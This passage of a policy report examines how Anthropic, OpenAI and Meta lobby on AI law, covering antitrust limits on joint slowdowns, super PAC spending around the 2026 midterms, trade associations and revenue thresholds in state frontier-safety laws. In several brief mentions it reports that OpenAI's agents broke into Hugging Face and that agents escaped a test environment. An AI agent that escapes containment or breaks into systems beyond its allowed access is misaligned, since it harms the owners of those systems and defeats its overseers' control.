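Amodei later wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he wanted. This overstates the similarity, because an outside auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord's wording, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to have permanent access to training and incident reports and a right to publish bad news. Meta could endorse the accord without accepting any limit on pace, and Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step" in a statement that The Western Journal's *White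 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces.

OpenAI signed the voluntary accord three weeks after saying that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Signing doesn't contradict its call for a law, and the accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps". Refusing an invitation from a president hostile to regulation would have achieved little. But by signing, both companies helped give the White House an answer to anyone who asked why there was no statute.

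### Why a joint slowdown may need antitrust protection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

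Anthropic can delay a model by six weeks on its own without breaking antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agree that each will delay by six weeks, a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output, and the companies might never get to argue that the delay made the public safer.

Older cases suggest that a safety motive would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Government encouragement may not protect the companies either, since the Court said in a 1940 case that tacit approval from officials would not have given oil companies immunity. The White House accord,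 in which the AI companies promise to meet and set standards, is therefore no substitute for an exemption, though standards for testing carry less risk than limits on development.

Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is far easier to defend under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already partly protects some joint research. Courts judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose.

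OpenAI's lobbying report mentioned protection for sharing information, which seems a modest request. Such protection might let two developers tell each other how their agents escaped a test environment without worrying that a plaintiff would call the conversation collusion. Amodei asked for much more. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. A waiver that let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development would cover the kind of coordination that antitrust law treats most strictly.

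Regulation avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey an agency's waiting period are not making an agreement with each other. The Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not punish joint appeals to government, so the companies may also lobby together for such a law. Amodei's November outline, in which an agency sets the thresholds, needs much less antitrust protection than coordination between the companies would.

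### The cartel objection

The best-known objection came from David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. In a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down without asking anyone. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He added that both had selfish reasons to slow down, since they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

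Sacks was right that the companies could act alone, and they have. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also delayed internal use of another model and moved staff to safety work. A critic quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't check whether that is true.

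However, there is a limit to what a company can do alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A company that slows down for six weeks loses a little, but one that slows down for a year while its rival does not may lose its customers. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If he meant an agreement between the two companies, it could break the same law he said they didn't need suspended.

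Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic argument more carefully. It argues that Anthropic accepts evaluators and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, because a burden the company has already taken on becomes an advantage once the state extends it to firms that had avoided it. The newspaper compares this to Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from the bans by selling it illegally. It says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, plays both parts.

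The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would strangle new companies, and questions the independence of the evaluators. It says METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, Accenture has a very large contract to lose, and few challengers could afford the same arrangement. These are good reasons for a government to license and pay the evaluators itself, an option Amodei's November outline leaves open, but weaker reasons for having no evaluators.

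The objection fits some parts of the plan much better than others. The cost of evaluators is partly fixed, so it weighs more on smaller firms. But a capability threshold restricts whichever company reaches it first, and a waiting period applies to a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Both would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while slower rivals caught up, and a cartel designed to protect the leaders would not normally start by limiting them. Much depends on whether the agency raised the thresholds as the leaders wanted, and on what "significantly more capable" meant in the statute.

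Il Foglio also doubted the need for any of this. Amodei predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and the newspaper complained that he did not explain how he reached that prediction. In its other article it suggested certified containment for tests, tight limits on what agents can access, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. These measures would address what went wrong in July but would do less about self-improvement, which was Amodei's main worry and is the real point of disagreement between the two sides.

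Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also questioned whether the antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

### The five questions

In the third quarter, OpenAI's lobbying report covered similar issues to its public call for national rules, unlike its earlier reports. Anthropic was less consistent that autumn. Amodei publicly demanded evaluators with deep access and a government able to hold companies back, while his lobbyists were circulating a bill with weaker evaluators and a high bar for federal action. Anthropic's public position conflicted much more sharply with the bill after the November essay, though the company had by then promised to revise the draft.

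Both companies published long statements of what they wanted, but there is less evidence of what they asked legislators for. Anthropic's leaked draft is the only bill text from either company in this period. OpenAI may have offered Congress wording on testing or antitrust, but that would not appear in its lobbying report.

Lehane's and Amodei's proposals would both constrain their companies more than having no federal law would. Amodei's would be far more restrictive because they include the power to stop a model. The antitrust exemption would relieve the companies of a legal constraint, and it could also entrench the leaders if it let them set terms for everyone else. The White House accord did not change any law.

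Requiring the evaluators would add little to Anthropic's burden because it had already accepted them, but the waiting period would add more. Anthropic said it would try 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted for the industry, so the law he described would require his company to wait longer than it had been willing to wait alone. For OpenAI, the clearest new obligation was to notify victims of a break-in. Much of the rest, including monitoring and outside assessment, resembled steps it said it had taken or agreed to take.

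By the end of November the accord was the only one of these federal proposals to have taken effect, and it has no legal force. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described US legislation as largely stalled but said this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The main federal text under discussion was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), written the day after Amodei published his principles, reported that they met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A bill in the new Congress would be a better test of both companies, because they would have to say whether they supported its penalties and its choice of enforcer.

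## Election spending and trade associations

Frontier developers and the people who run them can also influence AI law through election spending and trade associations. A company's LD-2 report doesn't give a position on any bill for either channel, and election money can far exceed a lobbying budget. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to one political group, nearly three times the $8.76 million that OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026. But neither the Brockmans' donation nor a trade association's letter comes directly from an AI company, so each case first requires establishing whose position it represents.

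### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Fortune (2025), Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, in 2024. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy and doesn't have to name its donors.

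Almost all the disclosed money came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, shows that the main committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

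Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. By the autumn, the network's committees had disclosed only $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money. The disclosed figure is the only one that can be checked. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI.

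Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It wants one national standard that would override state laws. Candidates it backed include Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, which includes a three-year freeze on some state rules.

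The group's spending is also partly opaque. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies that listed mail centres as their addresses. The Center alleged that this concealed which firms made the advertisements (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

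### Whose money was Brockman's?

OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, according to Inc. (2026). OpenAI responded on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), writing, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

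The FEC records support OpenAI's account of who paid, listing two individuals and no OpenAI entity. OpenAI may have abstained for legal reasons as well as on principle, because it sells to the government and federal contractors may not contribute to federal campaigns.

Brockman's explanation makes his political giving harder to separate from OpenAI. He told WIRED that it served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. The same article reports that the couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. In September 2026 Brockman signed the White House accord on AI safety on OpenAI's behalf. His gift should not be counted as a request from OpenAI, but it is strong evidence of what one of the company's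 most senior leaders wanted from Congress.

His goal overlaps with OpenAI's lobbying in one important respect, because the company asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to pre-empt state rules on frontier models. It fits badly with OpenAI's September 2026 call for binding national duties, though the timing makes the contradiction milder. Andreessen and Horowitz supplied nearly all the money the group raised in early 2026, so the Brockmans' gifts date from 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the company said that voluntary commitments were not enough.

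The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million for 2026, but in September the New York Times reported that they had backed out. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and against federal pre-emption of state law, and it later gave the same amount again. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of the second gift that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. It wanted the money to promote safety testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties, government power to slow or block dangerous models,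 and tighter export controls on chips.

Anthropic did not say at first that its February gift to Public First Action could not be used to influence elections. Major newspapers and Bloomberg reported it as election money, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. The restriction became public in April, when Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action by making the group look like a well-funded counterweight to Leading the Future. Anthropic also benefited if politicians believed that supporting its proposals would bring them campaign money.

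The restriction on Anthropic's money has limited effect. Public First Action has three affiliated super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Tax law bars a nonprofit of its type from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of the total. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. Anthropic's money also pays for advertisements that come close to campaigning. One told New Jersey voters that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

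Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By July, the three super PACs had disclosed $9.2 million in receipts but had already spent $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Dario Amodei as a funder of Public First. If that means a personal gift from Anthropic's chief executive, it would be the counterpart of Brockman's, but other accounts name only the company.

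Leading the Future is more transparent about its funding than Public First Action, since anyone can look up its largest donors, but Public First Action is clearer about the rules it wants.

### Meta's committees

Meta spends company money on elections through committees it created in 2025. They include the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates who favour AI development, and a separate committee for California. Meta said it would put tens of millions of dollars into them to resist what it called a patchwork of state laws. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees up to 22 June. That figure is weak evidence and may be far too low, because committees working on state races often report to state agencies instead of the Federal Election Commission.

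Of the three companies, Meta has the most direct link between its own funds and candidates. Its election campaign against state rules also conflicts least with its public positions, since it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and objected to SB 1047.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for the US House seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the 23 June primary would in effect choose the winner. Bores campaigned for compulsory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models. He also proposed taxing AI use to pay workers it displaced.

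Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and made Bores the only candidate it opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. This attack had little to do with the RAISE Act. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors, so the group probably chose the attack it thought would hurt Bores most with Democrats.

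| Spender | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | over $8m |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Micah Lasher | at least $10m |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network) | For Bores | over $13m |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3m |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people from the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5m |

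These figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, which also reports that employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. NDTV Profit puts the Public First network's share at $15 million.

Lasher, a former aide to Nadler and to Governor Hochul, won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 34 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The two main candidates had roughly equal outside support, with $19 million for Bores and at least $18 million on Lasher's side, counting Bloomberg's money and the $8 million spent against Bores. Many accounts left out Bloomberg's money, which makes Bores's supporters look ineffective.

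The effect of the money is hard to judge. Bores's chances on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered to 31 percent on the eve of the vote, though Lasher was the favourite throughout. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in May polls. The attacks brought him national coverage, while much of the money supporting him arrived late. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul, and he might well have won without any AI money in the race.

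The result gained the industry very little in policy terms. Lasher promised a moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also described the contest as one between the two companies. "Proxy war" describes the donors' allegiances fairly well but is misleading about the source of the money, because OpenAI gave nothing and Anthropic had barred its donations from election use.

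Defeating Bores was also meant as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending signals that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. He also argued that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws. Public First wanted to show politicians who lead such efforts that they could count on support.

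The warning provoked a backlash against the people who sent it. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger over attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Also in June, two Democratic operatives started Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC meant to counter Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI employees following the Bores race. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

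### The November results

| Race | Candidate | Backer and reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future network, $4.1m to $4.8m | Lost |
| House, Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future network, over $500,000 | Lost |
| House, North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future network, over $500,000 | Lost |
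| House, Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future network, over $300,000 in the primary | Won |
| Governor, Florida | Byron Donalds (R) | Leading the Future, over $2m | Won |
| House, California | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First, $3m | Won |
| House, North Carolina | Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First, over $1.6m in the primary | Won |

The figures come from NDTV Profit; *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026); *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News); and *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation). The estimates for Graham differ because two committees paid for her campaign advertising. One of them, Building the Future, only began spending in mid-October.

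Wiener's victory matters most for frontier safety law because he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Manny Rutinel, who helped write the Colorado AI Act that xAI sued to block, also won a House seat with Public First's help. Both will enter Congress in January, but the author of New York's major AI law lost his primary.

By Leading the Future's own count, 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the total. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The two rates aren't comparable because Leading the Future put much of its money behind candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

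A candidate's victory doesn't show that a donor has secured their vote on AI. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning.

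Public First cannot take much credit for the national result either. Democrats won nearly everywhere, including in places where AI groups spent nothing, and the local anger was mostly about data centres and electricity bills. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio on those issues, two years after Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him. Survey results differ on how much AI mattered. In research that Rogelberg cites from the first half of the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. In exit polls, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Voters may have changed their minds over the summer, but asking about AI and data centres together would also have raised the number.

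Leading the Future may not need a friendly majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that prefers no law to a strict one needs only enough allies to block a bill, so spending on safe seats could help it more than its losses suggest.

### Trade associations

Lobbying by trade associations is also hard to attribute to individual companies, and less information is available about it. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all belong to INCOMPAS. Amazon, Google and Facebook (now Meta) were early backers of the Chamber of Progress, whose founder, Kovacevich, had run public policy for Google.

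The widest documented gap between a member and its association concerns California's SB 53. CCIA and TechNet pressed for a weaker bill. Meta stayed silent while the bill was pending, leaving its association to argue for weaker enforcement, and welcomed the law only after it was signed. Similarly, Microsoft's chief scientist criticised the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that INCOMPAS wanted, but the company did not disown the association's position.

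In Illinois, the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice attacked the audits in SB 315 while OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. How much this counts against the two companies depends on whether they were paying members in May 2026. If they were, their dues helped fund opposition to a bill they publicly supported. Even then, their own testimony would be better evidence of their views, because associations often take positions that some members dislike. A member that testifies against its association's position accepts at least some friction with its peers, but it is fair to ask a member that says nothing whether it agrees with the association.

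### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' own joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, works differently from these groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical papers on how to test models and write safety protocols, supports outside safety research, and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. OpenAI's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026 lists antitrust protection for sharing information, which would make this sharing less risky.

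The forum is not a lobbying group in the way that TechNet is, and it isn't known to have taken a position on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It can still advise governments through public comments and answers to officials' requests, which don't count as lobbying contacts.

The forum's technical papers may also acquire legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices" in their safety protocols, and the forum is the obvious place for the largest developers to reach that consensus. If its members agreed on weak tests, a company could follow them and accurately describe its protocol as meeting the industry's standard.

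## Rules that weigh on rivals: size thresholds, chip export controls and foreign models

In nearly every dispute so far, critics have accused frontier developers of wanting regulation because it would hurt their competitors. The best-known example is from October 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. The state transparency laws that provoked him are weak evidence for the accusation. Anthropic's campaign to keep advanced chips out of China and OpenAI's requests concerning Chinese models are stronger evidence, although both companies also had serious security reasons.

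### What Sacks accused Anthropic of

On 13 October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the text of a speech about his fears for AI. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described "situational awareness" in AI systems, meaning signs that a model recognises its circumstances, as a symptom of something inside them that people can't fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

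Regulatory capture usually means something broader than what Sacks alleged. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it as a tendency for regulation to reflect, over time, the preferences of concentrated industry groups instead of the public's interests, so a captured regulator may well be lenient. Sacks's accusation was that a company seeks to entrench itself by promoting strict rules that smaller competitors will find harder to bear.

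His post claims that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it caused the state laws, that those laws hurt start-ups, and that this was the purpose. Documents can't settle whether Clark was as frightened as he said. But Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so his concern about safety at least predates his commercial interest in the rules.

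Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the surge in state AI laws is mostly wrong. Most of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic had publicly endorsed one frontier safety bill that year, California's SB 53, and Clark had criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad. Sacks had a better point about the ten-year moratorium, because Anthropic's lobbying against it helped to protect every state's AI laws, including those the company had no interest in.

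### The replies from Clark and Amodei

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Washington had not acted. He argued simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and said openness now might prevent the kind of harsh, reactive regulation that followed nuclear accidents.

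Amodei replied at greater length a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-up customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

That answer applies only to start-ups that build products on Claude. A start-up that trains its own frontier model competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic would gain if it struggled. The size threshold is therefore a much better defence than the customer list, as long as it exempts such start-ups.

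Outsiders' reactions added little evidence. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Greylock has invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that safety groups wanted to use their influence in California to impose AI rules on all of America. He was right about the reach of such laws, because those of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models people can use in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

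### Whom the thresholds cover

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the main duties | Smaller developers of such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 training operations and over $100m in computing cost; also versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at over $10m | Any developer of a covered model, whatever its revenue | Same duties as the largest |
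| SB 53, California (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500m in the previous year, including affiliates | Basic notice for each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower rules |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026) | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same test; these companies also pay the state's costs | As in California, without the whistleblower rules; academic research at New York universities is exempt |
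| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500m; yearly outside audit from 2028 | Lighter duties |

The SB 1047 figures come from the copy of the bill in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The Illinois thresholds come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All four laws start with a test of the computing power used in training, and very few models exceed 10^26 operations. A company that could pay for such a training run in 2024 was not an ordinary start-up, even if it was new. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models to exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the computing test will become less selective. As computing gets cheaper, the revenue test will increasingly decide which companies face the heavy duties.

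*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that the laws do place some duties on smaller frontier developers. But the penalty clauses name only large developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending act, lets the Attorney General seek penalties where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own protocol. A developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the act sets no penalty if it doesn't.

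Start-ups that adapt someone else's model also seem to be exempt. Both states add the computing power used for later modifications to that used for the original training, but they define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A small company that fine-tunes a large open-weight model has used only a tiny fraction of that.

The exemption could still shrink. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the legislature wrote that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A start-up founder could reasonably cite this as a reason to distrust size thresholds.

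In July 2025 Anthropic published a framework for transparency legislation that suggested stricter thresholds than the ones that became law. Its examples were revenue of around $100 million or yearly spending of around $1 billion on research or capital. The lower revenue figure would have covered more rivals. The spending test would also have covered well-funded companies without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist and has raised billions of dollars without releasing a product. Such a test would suit a company that wanted to handicap challengers, but also one worried about dangerous models, since danger depends on what a company trains and not on its sales. Anthropic went on to endorse SB 53 with a threshold that exempted such companies.

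### What compliance costs, and for whom

Published estimates of compliance costs are few and poor. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart produced the figures by asking several large language models to read the bill. He wrote the article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, to argue against the bill, and the version of the bill he described included outside audits that legislators later dropped. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which applied the same method to other rules, calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable".

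Even Rinehart's highest figure, 2,810 hours, would cost $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, or roughly 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. His estimate probably leaves out a lot, though, because the expensive part of a safety protocol is carrying it out. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes specialists, computing time and often an outside contractor. But the law would not add those testing costs for a company that already runs the tests voluntarily.

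Suppose that a law like SB 53 costs every covered company $10 million a year regardless of size, about eighteen times the top of Rinehart's range. The three invented companies below, which all train models above the computing threshold, illustrate how the burden would fall.

| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Cost under the law | Share of revenue | Share if nobody were exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
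| Giant | $20bn | $10m | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Rival just above the threshold | $550m | $10m | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Start-up below it | $50m | close to nothing | about 0% | 20% |

The rival just above the threshold is the one at a disadvantage. It gives up 36 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, while the start-up pays almost nothing. Without the exemption the law would cripple the start-up, so Amodei was right to present the threshold as protection. The law also imposes the full cost at once. Because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that grew from $495 million to $505 million would owe the whole $10 million the following year, as much as it had gained in sales.

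Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, which puts Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI far above it. The threshold is most likely to affect independent developers such as France's Mistral, if they train large enough models. Part of the cost will also grow with size, because a company that releases ten models has more to document than one that releases one. The real gap in burden is therefore probably smaller than in the table.

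New York's act could unintentionally put a heavier burden on the smaller companies it covers. It requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the new state office's running costs but doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. Shares based on revenue would be neutral, but equal shares would cost the smallest covered company as much as Google.

The same arithmetic weakens the case that Anthropic was seeking an advantage. Amodei put its revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion in 2024. A fixed cost of $10 million would have been 0.14 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.003 percent of Alphabet's. If the advantage came from fixed costs, Google had the most to gain from SB 53, yet it belonged to trade associations that fought the bill. Anthropic did have a smaller advantage that doesn't depend on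 size, because it already did most of what the law required and so the law cost it less than a competitor with no protocol.

SB 53 also spares most of the Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic on price, because their revenue is too low. Alibaba would be covered if its models exceed the computing threshold, though a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty in China. A company designing a law to hurt its rivals would be unlikely to leave out the cheapest ones.

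### Anthropic's lobbying for chip export controls

Chip controls are a larger part of Anthropic's recorded lobbying than any state law. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Congress and the White House have argued since 2022 about how tight the restrictions should be. Anthropic's 2026 lobbying reports include two bills that would tighten or enforce these restrictions, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

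The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can review large arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it after President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. The committee approved the bill by a wide bipartisan margin in January 2026. Judging by its public statements, Anthropic almost certainly supported the bill.

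Amodei has argued for chip export controls since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a far lower price. He wrote that the release made the controls more important, because access to millions of chips would decide whether China could match the United States. In April 2025 Anthropic supported the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy, and asked the government to tighten it. The Trump administration dropped the rule weeks later. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei wrote that the real threat to American leadership was "filling [China's] data centers with US chips they can't make themselves."

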